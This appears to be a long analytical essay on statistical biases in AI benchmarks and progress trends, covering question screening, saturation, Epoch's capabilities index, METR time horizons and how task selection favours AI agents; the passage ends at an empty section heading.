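The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designs every version of its ARC-AGI puzzles to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The third version consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation included a game only if at least two of them completed every level. It also required that a program pressing buttons at random win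 a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. A random player is such a weak filter that this rule hardly affects the scores of capable models, and the difficulty for AI comes instead from the type of game the designers chose.

Four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the same standard setup in November, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

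The models improved greatly, but the size of the rise also depends on how ARC Prize ran and scored the test. In March it used no harness, the software around a model that manages its memory and tools. By September its standard harness let a model carry forward notes it had saved. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness.

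The scoring formula also lets gains in efficiency account for most of the scale. A model's score on a level is the ratio of the human number of actions to the model's, squared. The foundation stops a model at about five times the human number, so a model that completed every level just within that limit would score roughly 4%. It could reach 70% without solving any new level by cutting its actions to about 1.2 times the human number, roughly a fourfold gain in efficiency.

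### Truncation from below

In the simple model with difficulty residuals, let s be the ability of the screening model. It fails a task of length x when the residual e is above s − x, and only those tasks enter the suite. A later model of ability a, greater than s, solves the ones with residuals up to a − x. Its success rate at length x is

[Φ((a − x)/σ) − Φ((s − x)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((s − x)/σ)]

The numerator is the share of all tasks of that length that the later model solves and the screening model fails. The denominator is the share that the screening model fails. The measured horizon is the task length at which this ratio equals one half. With σ = 2, models whose true log₂ horizons are s + 2, s + 4 and s + 6 have measured log₂ horizons of about s + 1.37, s + 3.94 and s + 6.00. The screening model solves nothing in the suite, so it has no measurable horizon.

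The filter removes mostly short tasks. A screening model with a one-hour horizon solves 84% of 15-minute tasks, so the 16% that remain are unusually hard for their length, and a slightly better model still fails many of them. A much better model has its horizon among long tasks. The screening model failed nearly all of those, so the filter removed almost none of them.

The table assumes a screening model with a true horizon of one hour and a steady true doubling time of seven months.

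| Months after the screening model | True horizon | Measured horizon | Measured doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | none | – |
| 7 | 2 hours | 27 minutes | – |
| 14 | 4 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.8 months |
| 28 | 16 hours | 15.3 hours | 5.5 months |
| 42 | 64 hours | 64 hours | 6.8 months |

Progress appears two and a half times as fast as the true rate just after the launch, then nearly matches it. Deleting tasks that no model solves produces the same false doubling times in reverse order. Deletion inflates the newest models' horizons, while screening shortens those of the first models after the launch. Both make the trend too steep. A single line through the four measurable models here gives a doubling time of 5.1 months.

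The error grows with σ. The model with a true horizon of four hours has a measured horizon of 2.9 hours if σ is 1.8 and 1.1 hours if σ is 2.9.

Dropping tasks that every model solves is the same truncation, with the weakest model as the screener. Google DeepMind used such a rule for a benchmark of elementary questions, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026). The researchers ran each candidate question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one run went wrong. One of the five was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, so a question could be kept because that model alone got it wrong, even if the four larger models always answered correctly. A weak screener distorts comparisons between strong models less than a strong screener would, because the strong models already perform well above its level.

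### Regression to the mean

The simple model leaves out chance. An AI model may fail a question once and solve it on the next attempt, so some questions pass screening only because the model happened to fail them that time.

Let p be the probability that the screening model answers a given question correctly. The question survives one run with probability 1 − p. If the developers then run the same model again on the survivors, its expected score is

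E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

where E stands for the average over all candidate questions. Suppose that p is 0.5 for 40 questions out of 100 and zero for the rest. The model fails the 60 hopeless questions and about 20 of the uncertain ones, so 80 enter the benchmark. Its score at screening was 0% by construction. On the rerun it solves about ten of the 80, or 12.5%, without having improved at all. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Requiring three failed runs leaves only about five uncertain questions among 65 and cuts the expected rerun score to 3.8%.

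Letting contributors resubmit rejected questions weakens the filter. If they can resubmit each one once, about 30 of the 40 uncertain questions get through, and the expected rerun score rises to 16.7%. With unlimited attempts it would be 20%, the model's average on the unscreened pool. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues encouraged contributors to alter a question, for example by changing the number of answer choices, when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Some of the 70,000 attempts were therefore probably repeats.

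The four panel models in the exam's table scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the rerun. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to randomness in the models' answers, but part of the explanation is that a multiple-choice question could be admitted even if one panel model had solved it, and about 24% of the questions are multiple-choice. Each panel model still got at least 92% of its answers wrong, so the effect of luck was small compared with the rise to GPT-5's 25.3%. But luck could easily account for a difference of a few points near the bottom, and Phan and colleagues warn that small rises near zero "are not strongly indicative of progress".

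The same effect occurs when accuracy is near 100%. Suppose that each of the five models on the Google panel answers every candidate question correctly 99% of the time. Only 18% of the questions would then get at least one wrong answer in 20 runs and enter the benchmark. On those questions, the models would have an error rate of 5.5% in the screening runs but 1% on a rerun.

A chart avoids this error if every point, including the first, comes from a fresh run on the finished benchmark. If the models used for screening were instead recorded at zero because they had failed every admitted question, the chart would show progress that never happened.

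### Screening against one developer's models

A fresh run on the surviving questions does not make the comparison between developers fair. Two equally able models might each have a 50% chance on 40 of 100 questions and no chance on the rest, with unrelated strengths. If only the first model is used for screening, its expected score on the surviving questions is 12.5%, while the second model's is still 20% because the filter did not use its results. With three screening runs, the first model's expected score falls to 3.8% and the second's stays at 20%. Repeating the screening runs reduces regression to the mean but increases the first model's disadvantage.

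Real models tend to fail the same questions, which shrinks the gap. The gap disappears if the two models are equally likely to answer each question correctly. But a developer's next model probably shares some training data and methods with the screening model, and to that extent it also shares the weaknesses that the benchmark selected for. The penalty can therefore persist after the screening model is replaced. A trend line through the best model at each date would then jump when another developer takes the lead, even if the two developers' models were equally good on unscreened tasks.

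Four of the six panel models that attempted the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam were OpenAI's. DeepSeek R1, from a Chinese developer with no model on the panel, scored highest at launch, with 8.5% against 8.0% for OpenAI's o1. A penalty on developers with panel models would produce this pattern, but the gap is smaller than the margin of error, and R1 answered only the text questions.

Google's panel was more balanced, with two models of its own, two of Anthropic's and one of OpenAI's. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that no Google model leads the company's own benchmark. Screening could have contributed to that result, but a rival model could also be more reliable. To distinguish these explanations, Google would have to run the same models on the questions it rejected.

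### Why successive benchmarks seem to fall faster

Charts of AI progress often show one curve for each benchmark, rising from near zero to near the maximum, with newer curves steeper than older ones. The ARC series follows this pattern. Scores on the first version stayed below 20% for five years, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). On the second, the winning score in the foundation's competition rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Scores on the third rose from under 1% to 70.3% in about eight months.

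Newer benchmarks can show steeper score curves even when progress is steady. Suppose the difficulty of a pool of questions follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three doublings, and the best models gain one doubling every seven months. If a benchmark's developers remove every question solved by a model that can solve half the pool, it takes 14 months for new models to solve half of the remaining questions. For a second benchmark, screened from the same pool when models solve 80% of it, reaching the same score takes nine months. For a third, screened at 95%, it takes less than seven. The time shrinks because each cut falls further into the upper tail of the distribution, where the remaining questions are concentrated closer to the cut.

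This acceleration disappears if question writers make each new pool harder at the same rate as models improve. It is also a poor explanation for the ARC series, since the foundation replaced its static puzzles with games for the third version and so drew on a new pool. It fits a series of academic exams better, because the writers are always human experts and can't make their questions harder indefinitely.

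A near-zero score at launch is also a poor guide to how long a benchmark will last. Suppose developers draw tasks from a much harder pool, of which the best current model solves 1%, and don't screen them. With the same spread of difficulty and rate of progress, models would need 49 months to reach 50% on this benchmark, compared with nine months on the benchmark screened at 80%, which starts at about the same score.

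Screening removes the easy questions that models well above the screener all solve, which lowers those models' percentage scores and widens the gaps between them. If the filter removes 80% of the pool, a score of 84% on the whole pool becomes 20%, and 88% becomes 40%, so a four-point gain now doubles the score.

In Humanity's Last Exam, about 81% of the attempts did not get past the panel of models. If each attempt had been a separate question, later models could solve all the rejected ones, and the final exam were a fair sample of the rest, Claude 4 Sonnet's 7.8% would correspond to about 83% on all the submitted questions. GPT-5's 25.3% would correspond to about 86%. These assumptions are generous, but the calculation shows how a gap of three points on all the questions that experts proposed can become a threefold difference on those that stumped the models of 2024.

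### Leaving out the first models

Analysts can reduce this distortion by ignoring the start of a benchmark's curve and comparing only later models, if they wait long enough for those models to appear. In the table for truncation from below, where the true doubling time is seven months, the fitted doubling time is 5.1 months with all four measurable models, 6.1 without the first and 6.8 with only the last two.

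Waiting for usable models takes time and requires a wide range of task difficulty. With σ = 2, the first usable model is about four doublings above the screener, meaning its horizon is 16 times as long. Reaching that point takes 28 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 16 months if it doubles every four. A trend needs several models beyond that point, and the suite must still contain enough tasks that they fail. METR's suite can cover several such models more easily than most because its tasks range from seconds to many hours. A benchmark with a narrow range of difficulty may saturate before the first usable model appears.

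Waiting corrects a time horizon because the horizon moves to task lengths where the filter removed few tasks. A percentage score stays stretched, however, because the easy questions are still missing. Waiting also doesn't remove a penalty that a developer's later models have inherited.

The reply also depends on screening happening only once. Phan and colleagues plan to add questions regularly to a version called HLE-Rolling. If they test each new batch against the models current at the time, every update will restart the biased early stretch.

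## Retiring saturated benchmarks and joining new ones to the old

Even a carefully screened benchmark eventually saturates, and either keeping it or moving to a harder one can distort the measured trend. Keeping it makes progress look slower than it is, while replacing it makes the trend depend on how the analyst converts scores on the new benchmark into the units of the old.

### How common saturation is

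Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines 60 text-based benchmarks for saturation, most of them taken from widely cited papers and from the reports that large AI developers publish with their models.

They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark allows. They measured this with an index between 0 and 1:

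saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the gap between them, roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. The index is close to 1 when the measured gap is small relative to SE. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating, the team calculated it as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. If the best and fifth-best scores on a 1,000-question test are 90% and 88%, the index is 0.94, but with the usual standard error it would be 0.13, which counts as low. When the team tried the usual formula, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the overall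 ranking of benchmarks changed little. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so a test on which the top five models all scored 20% would count as saturated too.

The saturated share rises only from 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, and this trend is not statistically significant. The sample may understate the effect of age, because Akhtar and colleagues needed an up-to-date table of model scores for each benchmark, and a benchmark that everyone abandoned after it saturated is unlikely to have one.

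They found no sign that open-ended questions last longer than multiple-choice ones. Private test sets didn't help either, but the sample included only four. Benchmarks built by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Benchmarks with more questions were also less saturated, partly because a larger test has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower saturation index.

### Keeping the old benchmark

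Suppose the best models gain one unit of capability a year and a benchmark has a slope of 1 in the index's formula. If they start at 50%, their scores in the next four years are 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain in score shrinks from 23 points to 3, even though capability rises steadily.

An analyst can undo this by converting each score to log-odds, which rise by one unit every year. But the conversion magnifies small errors near the ceiling. On a 100-question test, a model that gets 99 answers right instead of 98 gains 0.7 units, equal to more than eight months of progress.

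The conversion also fails if the analyst assumes the wrong ceiling. Suppose that 10% of the official answers are incorrect, so no model can score above 90%, but the analyst assumes a ceiling of 100%. A model that improves from two units above the benchmark's difficulty to three then appears to gain only 0.45 units, and improving from three to four appears to add only 0.24.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

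A harder benchmark can separate the best models again, but its scores are in different units from the old one's. The index joins the two benchmarks through models tested on both. In the example below, the old benchmark sets the scale, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

| Model | Score on old benchmark | Score on new benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 12% | 1 |
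| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not tested | 73% | 4 |

On the old benchmark, the log-odds of A's and B's scores are 1 and 2, so their capabilities are 1 and 2. On the new benchmark, their log-odds are −2 and −1. One unit of capability again corresponds to one unit of log-odds, so the new benchmark also has a slope of 1, and its difficulty must be 3. Model C's score of 73% has log-odds of about 1, so its capability is one unit above that difficulty, or 4.

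Suppose B happened to score 92% on the old benchmark instead of 88%. The gap between A and B grows to 1.44 units, the new benchmark's slope falls to 0.69, and C's estimated capability rises to 5.3. Every later gain on the new benchmark also looks 44% larger than it should.

Models that link an old benchmark to a new one are often in B's position, close to the old ceiling and well below the new benchmark's difficulty. Four extra points add 0.44 units of log-odds at 88%, but only 0.16 at 50%.

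The actual fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. Ho and colleagues started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then used a least-squares routine to adjust them until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They fixed one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. With enough overlap, many models help to determine each slope, so a single lucky score distorts the fit less than in the example. But overlap is limited, since the dataset had only 19% of the possible scores.

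Ho and colleagues used regularisation, which penalises large parameter values, to stop sparse data from producing extreme estimates. But the penalty also biases the estimates. If it lowers a steep benchmark's slope too much, the same gain in score counts as a larger gain in capability.

The penalty matters most when few models were tested on both benchmarks. A single shared model gives one equation for two unknowns, the new benchmark's slope and its difficulty. If no model was tested on both and no chain of other benchmarks connects them, the scores contain no information about the benchmarks' relative position, and the penalty determines the number the routine returns.

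Epoch AI's current list of inputs to the index still includes old benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag. They drop out at the frontier of the trend only because developers stop running new models on them. Epoch AI refits the index on all the data as new scores arrive, so a model's index value can change slightly even if its own benchmark scores have not.

School testing has the same problem. To track pupils' growth, testing specialists put exams for successive grades on one scale, a process called vertical scaling. Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that pupils' progress can seem to speed up or slow down depending on which scaling method is used, and that there is little evidence to show which method is right.

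Even small changes to a test can distort a measured trend. In 1986 the US National Assessment of Educational Progress showed reading scores falling implausibly fast among 9- and 17-year-olds. Investigators later gave the old and new versions to comparable groups of pupils and traced much of the drop to changes in the test, such as the order and timing of questions.

### Epoch's tests of the method

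To check how far the trend depends on their choices, Ho and colleagues refitted the scale on 100 random subsets of the benchmarks. The median pace was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the anchor benchmark also made little difference. The trend therefore doesn't depend on a handful of benchmarks. However, refitting on random subsets can't reveal a fault that most of the newer benchmarks share, because the subsets share it too.

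The team also replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The line fitted the scores about equally well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-shaped curve. Each version still assumes that the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and steepness.

Another check tested whether developers were tuning models to particular benchmarks. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results leading developers publish than on others, equivalent to two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps of that size.

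Ho and colleagues then tested whether the method could detect an acceleration in simulated data. In the simulation, benchmark difficulty rose steadily while the models' rate of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months. But it also produced false positives in 38% of simulations without an acceleration, and in as many as 54% under some conditions. If an acceleration is as likely as not beforehand, and the method never misses one, a 38% false positive rate means that a detected acceleration has a 72% chance of being real.

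Real data are harder to link than the simulated data. In the simulation, each model took a random quarter of all the benchmarks, whatever their age, whereas real developers mostly run new models on new benchmarks. The team also kept only simulated scores between 5% and 95%. The simulated scores followed the curve the index assumes, so the test could not show what happens when real benchmarks depart from it.

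On the real data, the method placed a break in April 2024. The rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of the twofold threshold for calling it an acceleration.

### The argument that newer benchmarks created the 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on the published index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024, and considers the two results consistent. Lewis argues that a similar change in the tests may have produced both.

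The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Many new benchmarks also appeared that year, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. When Lewis ran Epoch's code, benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes that were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones, or about twice as steep without regularisation. Lewis suspects that evaluators had begun "giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models", which tilted the index's scale towards the skills in which new models were improving fastest.

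Two other measures give the idea some support. Epoch's mathematics index combines one benchmark from before 2024 with several later ones. The older benchmark's slope is 30–40% lower than those of the later ones, and Lewis thinks the trend bends less in this index than in the main one, where the slopes changed more. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a low slope, shows no acceleration. Lewis treats it as a partial control because it involves no switch to benchmarks with higher slopes.

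WeirdML is an imperfect control because it also tests different skills under different conditions. Lewis calls the overall evidence "far from conclusive". The newer benchmarks might really be sharper, in which case the index correctly allows for the difference. Or the older ones might only seem less sharp, because most models in the data are recent and score near the ceilings of those benchmarks, where a slope is hard to estimate.

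### What has to go wrong for the argument to hold

Steeper benchmarks alone do not produce a false acceleration. If the new benchmark in the three-model example were twice as steep, the log-odds of A and B on it would differ by 2 instead of 1. The fitted slope would be 2, and C's estimated capability would still be 4. A correctly specified item response model accounts for the change in slope, so a false acceleration can appear only if at least one of the model's assumptions fails.

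Regularisation could be exaggerating the acceleration. A fitted slope that is too low exaggerates progress by the ratio of the true slope to the fitted one. Suppose that newer benchmarks are truly twice as steep as older ones on the same capability scale, and that regularisation reduces this to 1.5 times. If the fits with and without regularisation reproduce the scores equally well, recent progress looks about 1.33 times too fast compared with earlier progress. Correcting for that would cut a 1.95-fold acceleration to about 1.5-fold. This estimate is rough because Lewis compared the slopes with and without regularisation but not the trends.

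The curves might also have different shapes. Suppose 5% of a new benchmark's questions are so easy that every model answers them correctly. Weak models then all score slightly above 5%, which hides the differences between them. If the two linking models are three and four units below the benchmark's difficulty, the fitted slope is 0.38 instead of 1. A later model that improves from one unit above the difficulty to two appears to gain 2.6 units. Epoch corrects for guessing, but a few unusually easy questions can have this effect even when models don't guess.

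An undetected ceiling on the old benchmark has the opposite effect. If 10% of the answers in its key are wrong, two linking models that are two and three units above its difficulty appear only 0.45 units apart. The new benchmark then appears 2.2 times as steep as it really is, and all later progress looks too slow. Newer benchmarks can therefore have higher fitted slopes even when the index understates recent progress.

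Lewis is most suspicious of the assumption that a single number can describe a model's ability. For example, suppose old benchmarks test general knowledge, new ones test reasoning, and both skills improve by one unit a year until 2024. The models used to link the benchmarks are equally good at both skills, so the join is correct. If reasoning then improves by two units a year while knowledge still improves by one, an index that relies on the new benchmarks shows the rate of progress doubling, although only reasoning has sped up.

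The index tilts further toward a skill when more benchmarks test it. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty roughly doubles its weight. Ten new mathematics and coding benchmarks can likewise outweigh a single test of another skill, even if the ten measure much the same thing.

### The join inside METR's suite

METR's suite also joins two sets of tasks, the SWAA tasks of up to 30 seconds and the HCAST tasks, which start at one minute. Lewis argues that the longer tasks discriminate more sharply between models because each one is a chain of small steps. If a model completes a single step 95% of the time, it completes 20 in a row 36% of the time. Raising the rate per step to 98% raises the rate for the chain to 67%. A gain of three points on the short tasks would then correspond to a gain of 31 points on the long ones, so steady progress could seem to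 speed up once a model has mastered the short tasks.

The time horizon fit cannot correct for this, because it uses one slope per model for all tasks. Lewis illustrates the problem with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a horizon of 719 minutes. Changing its failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

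That error is too small to explain much of the trend. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Opus 4.6 followed 35 months later, and the two horizons imply a doubling time of about 4.6 months. Cutting the later horizon by 25% lengthens this to 4.9 months. The timing also fits Lewis's account poorly, since GPT-4's horizon was already above the join 19 months before the October 2024 break. But the effect may continue after the horizon passes the join, because models with longer horizons still fail some of the shortest tasks.

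### Epoch's evidence for a real acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the claim on four measures: the main index, METR's time horizons, the mathematics index and an index built from WeirdML. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data in each series and compared how well they predicted later models. On every measure except WeirdML, curves with a constant pace predicted less accurately than curves in which progress sped up. The best predictions came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast.

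The analysis addresses some of the measurement objections. Its conclusions held when the analysts counted only major releases, and when they interpolated between releases so that more frequent launches would not look like faster progress. The mathematics index also estimates a separate slope for every question, so it can capture differences in discrimination that a single slope per benchmark would miss. But better forecasts do not rule out a tilted scale, because a persistent tilt also makes future scores predictable.

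Epoch attributes the WeirdML result to the benchmark's conditions, which recent training has not targeted: models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest break reliably. Epoch warns that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results, so the speed-up may not extend to other work. Epoch and Lewis both allow that the acceleration may be narrower than the word "capabilities" suggests.

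In more recent data, the best reasoning models improve by 14 points a year and non-reasoning ones by 6, according to Epoch AI. The accompanying table shows that non-reasoning models also began to improve faster. The best of them barely improved between March 2023 and February 2024, from 126.2 points for GPT-4 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4.5 reached 137.6 a year later. Reasoning at length can't explain that rise, but better training of all models or a faulty join between old and new benchmarks could. The early values are also uncertain, with a 90% interval for GPT-4 from 120.8 to 130.1.

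Several refits could help separate these explanations. Analysts could score each model only on benchmarks older than itself, or let a benchmark's slope differ between models released before and after it. They could also use only benchmarks with similar slopes, or rate each benchmark by how much multi-step reasoning it requires and see whether adjusting for that removes the break. Simulations could show how much the curves' shapes would have to differ to create a break of the observed size.

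If the break disappeared, it could still be real, because each restriction discards data. Lewis expected the extra noise to hide even a real change, and so did not refit the index on subsets of benchmarks. A break that survived several of these tests would be stronger evidence of a real change.

Agreement between the index and METR's results will also become less informative, because METR's time horizons are now one of the index's inputs.

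### Doublings between two minutes and half an hour

Nguyen and Fithian used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to fit a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, even though human time is supposed to give every doubling a clear meaning.

A model whose horizon grows from 2 to 30 minutes has gone through almost four doublings. The curve rises only a little over that range, so a small improvement in the model is enough to produce them. If the curve were completely flat there, the model would succeed equally often on 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and the slightest improvement would move its horizon across the whole range. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

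They tested the curve on groups of tasks left out of the fit. On average, it predicted success better than a straight line did on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era.

METR's chart does not show a sudden leap in this range because its method assumes a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). The steps on METR's chart are therefore close to equal steps in ability, but its labels in minutes are unreliable between 2 and 30 minutes, and correcting them makes the steps unequal.

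This weakens time horizons as a second source of evidence for the 2024 acceleration. The frontier crossed most of the curve's flat stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1, which had a 39-minute horizon, in December 2024. During that period, a change in the doubling time of corrected horizons could come from the shape of the curve rather than a change in how fast models improved.

The same problem could return whenever evaluators add longer tasks. Difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond the current range, and a method that assumes it does would not reveal a new flat or steep stretch.

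## Choosing tasks that suit AI agents

Evaluators shape a suite before they score any model. They need tasks that run on their own computers, end in a result they can check, and cost little enough to repeat many times. Keeping only tasks that models fail makes a suite unusually hard for AI, but these practical requirements mostly make it easier, because much of the work they exclude is difficult for agents.

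### What the practical requirements exclude

METR describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, with clear success criteria that a program can check. Lee (2026) points out in *The most famous chart in AI might be obsolete soon* that most benchmarks share these features but much human work does not. METR's example of an eight-hour task, building a payment processing system, shows what each requirement excludes.

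An engineer at a company would ask the finance department which currencies a system must handle, wait for answers from the bank, and adjust to colleagues' changes to the same code. A self-contained version of this work puts every requirement in the instructions and involves no colleagues. Thomas Kwa wrote in METR's January 2026 note that none of the suite's tasks involves a conversation with a person, although most jobs that take people months require collaboration.

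The task must also need little prior context. An engineer who has worked on the company's code for years would know where to start, but the professionals who set METR's human times are seeing the code for the first time. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a small set of METR's own programming issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. AI agents performed about as well as expected from the contractors' times, and worse than expected from the maintainers' times. METR therefore compares a time horizon to the work of a new hire or a remote contractor. Measured in maintainers' time, the same horizon would be 5 to 18 times shorter.

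Agents work on the suite's tasks through code and text commands, so the suite leaves out most work that depends on reading a screen, clicking on it or handling objects. In January 2026, Kwa estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet at about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

Automatic scoring excludes anything a program cannot check. For example, a test can confirm that code processes a payment, but not that colleagues will be able to understand and extend that code.

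Finally, every model attempts every task several times from the same starting point, so each attempt has to be easy to repeat and reverse. This excludes moving a company's live payment records to a new system, because a mistake costs real money and the engineer gets only one try. It also excludes tasks that need weeks of waiting or large amounts of computing power.

### Why automatically scored tasks resemble training

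AI developers have almost the same requirements when they train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. This works best with self-contained tasks that are easy to repeat and score. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

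Any task that a program can grade can also serve as a training task. Kwa concludes that METR could avoid overstating real-world performance only by building gradable tasks more realistic than the AI companies' own, which is hard. *How to game the METR plot* similarly objects that METR's suite concentrates on areas such as cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, where developers are trying to improve their models.

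This differs from contamination because the model need not have seen any task in the suite. Practice on thousands of similar tasks is enough to make it better at this kind of work than at work in general. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the employees' tasks were also harder, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of training.

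### Level or slope

Whether this kind of selection distorts a trend depends on how the advantage it gives AI varies with task length. As in the simple model with difficulty residuals, target tasks of length x (in log₂ minutes) have an average difficulty of x, and an AI model of ability a has a log₂ horizon of a.

Suppose that the tasks in the suite are easier for AI than the target tasks by the same factor at every length. Their average difficulty is x − c, where c is the advantage in doublings. The measured horizon is the length at which x − c = a, so

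x = a + c

Every model's log₂ horizon rises by c, so the doubling time stays the same.

Now suppose that the advantage grows with task length, so that the average difficulty is (1 − k)x. The measured horizon is the length at which (1 − k)x = a, so

x = a / (1 − k)

When ability doubles, the measured horizon rises by 1/(1 − k) doublings, so the measured doubling time is the true one multiplied by 1 − k. If k = 0.2, a true doubling time of 7 months is measured as 5.6 months.

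With this value of k, the suite's one-minute tasks are as hard for AI as ordinary one-minute tasks. Its 16-minute tasks are as hard as ordinary tasks of 9 minutes, and its 68-hour tasks are as hard as ordinary tasks of 13 hours. The table shows both cases for four models, each released 28 months after the previous one, with a true doubling time of seven months.

| True horizon | Measured horizon if every task is one doubling easier | Measured horizon if k = 0.2 |
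|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 16 minutes | 32 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 4.3 hours | 8.5 hours | 17 hours |
| 68 hours | 137 hours | 546 hours |
| Measured doubling time | 7 months | 5.6 months |

A positive k is plausible because the practical requirements tend to remove more from long jobs than from short ones. A one-minute fact lookup is fairly self-contained. A month of work normally includes meetings, changed plans and other people's mistakes, and few of these would appear in a month-long task in a suite. But k could be negative if evaluators simplified short tasks more than long ones. The measured trend would then be too shallow, and with k = −0.2 the measured doubling time would be 8.4 months.

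The same algebra applies to errors in human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in these times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A bias that grows with task difficulty could change the doubling time more, and the available data could not rule out such a bias.

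Kwa and colleagues found a bias of that kind when they repeated their method on SWE-bench Verified. The doubling time was about 70 days, against 143 days on their own suite for models released in 2024. The human times for SWE-bench Verified are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code. Compared with the times contractors actually took, these estimates were too short mainly for the easiest tasks. This error shortens the horizons of weak models more than those of strong ones, which steepens the trend. If it accounted for the whole difference between the two doubling times, k would be about 0.5.

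A suite's own data cannot reveal k. For tasks of difficulty (1 − k)x, the success curve is

logit P = b(a − (1 − k)x) = b(1 − k) · (a/(1 − k) − x)

This has the same form as the original fit, with a flatter slope of b(1 − k) and a longer log₂ horizon of a/(1 − k). It fits the scores just as well, so an analyst who sees only the suite has no reason to suspect a problem. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve has the same limitation. Its difficulty scale is arbitrary, so it can't show whether difficulty rises as steeply as it would for ordinary work. Estimating k requires scores on tasks that the practical requirements would have excluded.

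### When the advantage changes over time

The advantage can also depend on when a model was released. Suppose true horizons double six times in 42 months. If developers train newer models on more and more tasks that resemble the suite, the earliest model may have no advantage, while the latest model's measured horizon may be twice its true horizon. The measured horizon then doubles seven times, and the doubling time appears to be 6 months instead of 7.

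An advantage that shrinks as models improve instead makes progress look slower. A text environment spares an agent from having to click on the right part of a screen, which helps only models that often misclick. If this help adds one doubling to the earliest model's horizon and nothing to the latest model's, the measured horizon doubles five times instead of six, and the doubling time appears to be 8.4 months instead of 7.

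Evaluators may also adapt the suite to each year's agents, for instance by adding tasks that need a web browser once agents can use one well. If they test each year's models only on that year's tasks, and the advantage this gives the models is always the same size, only the level of the trend changes. Rerunning old models on the new tasks normally makes a comparison fairer, but here it introduces a bias because the old models lose the advantage they had on tasks chosen for them. If they lose one doubling, the 42-month trend again shows a doubling time of 6 months.

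### The messiness analysis

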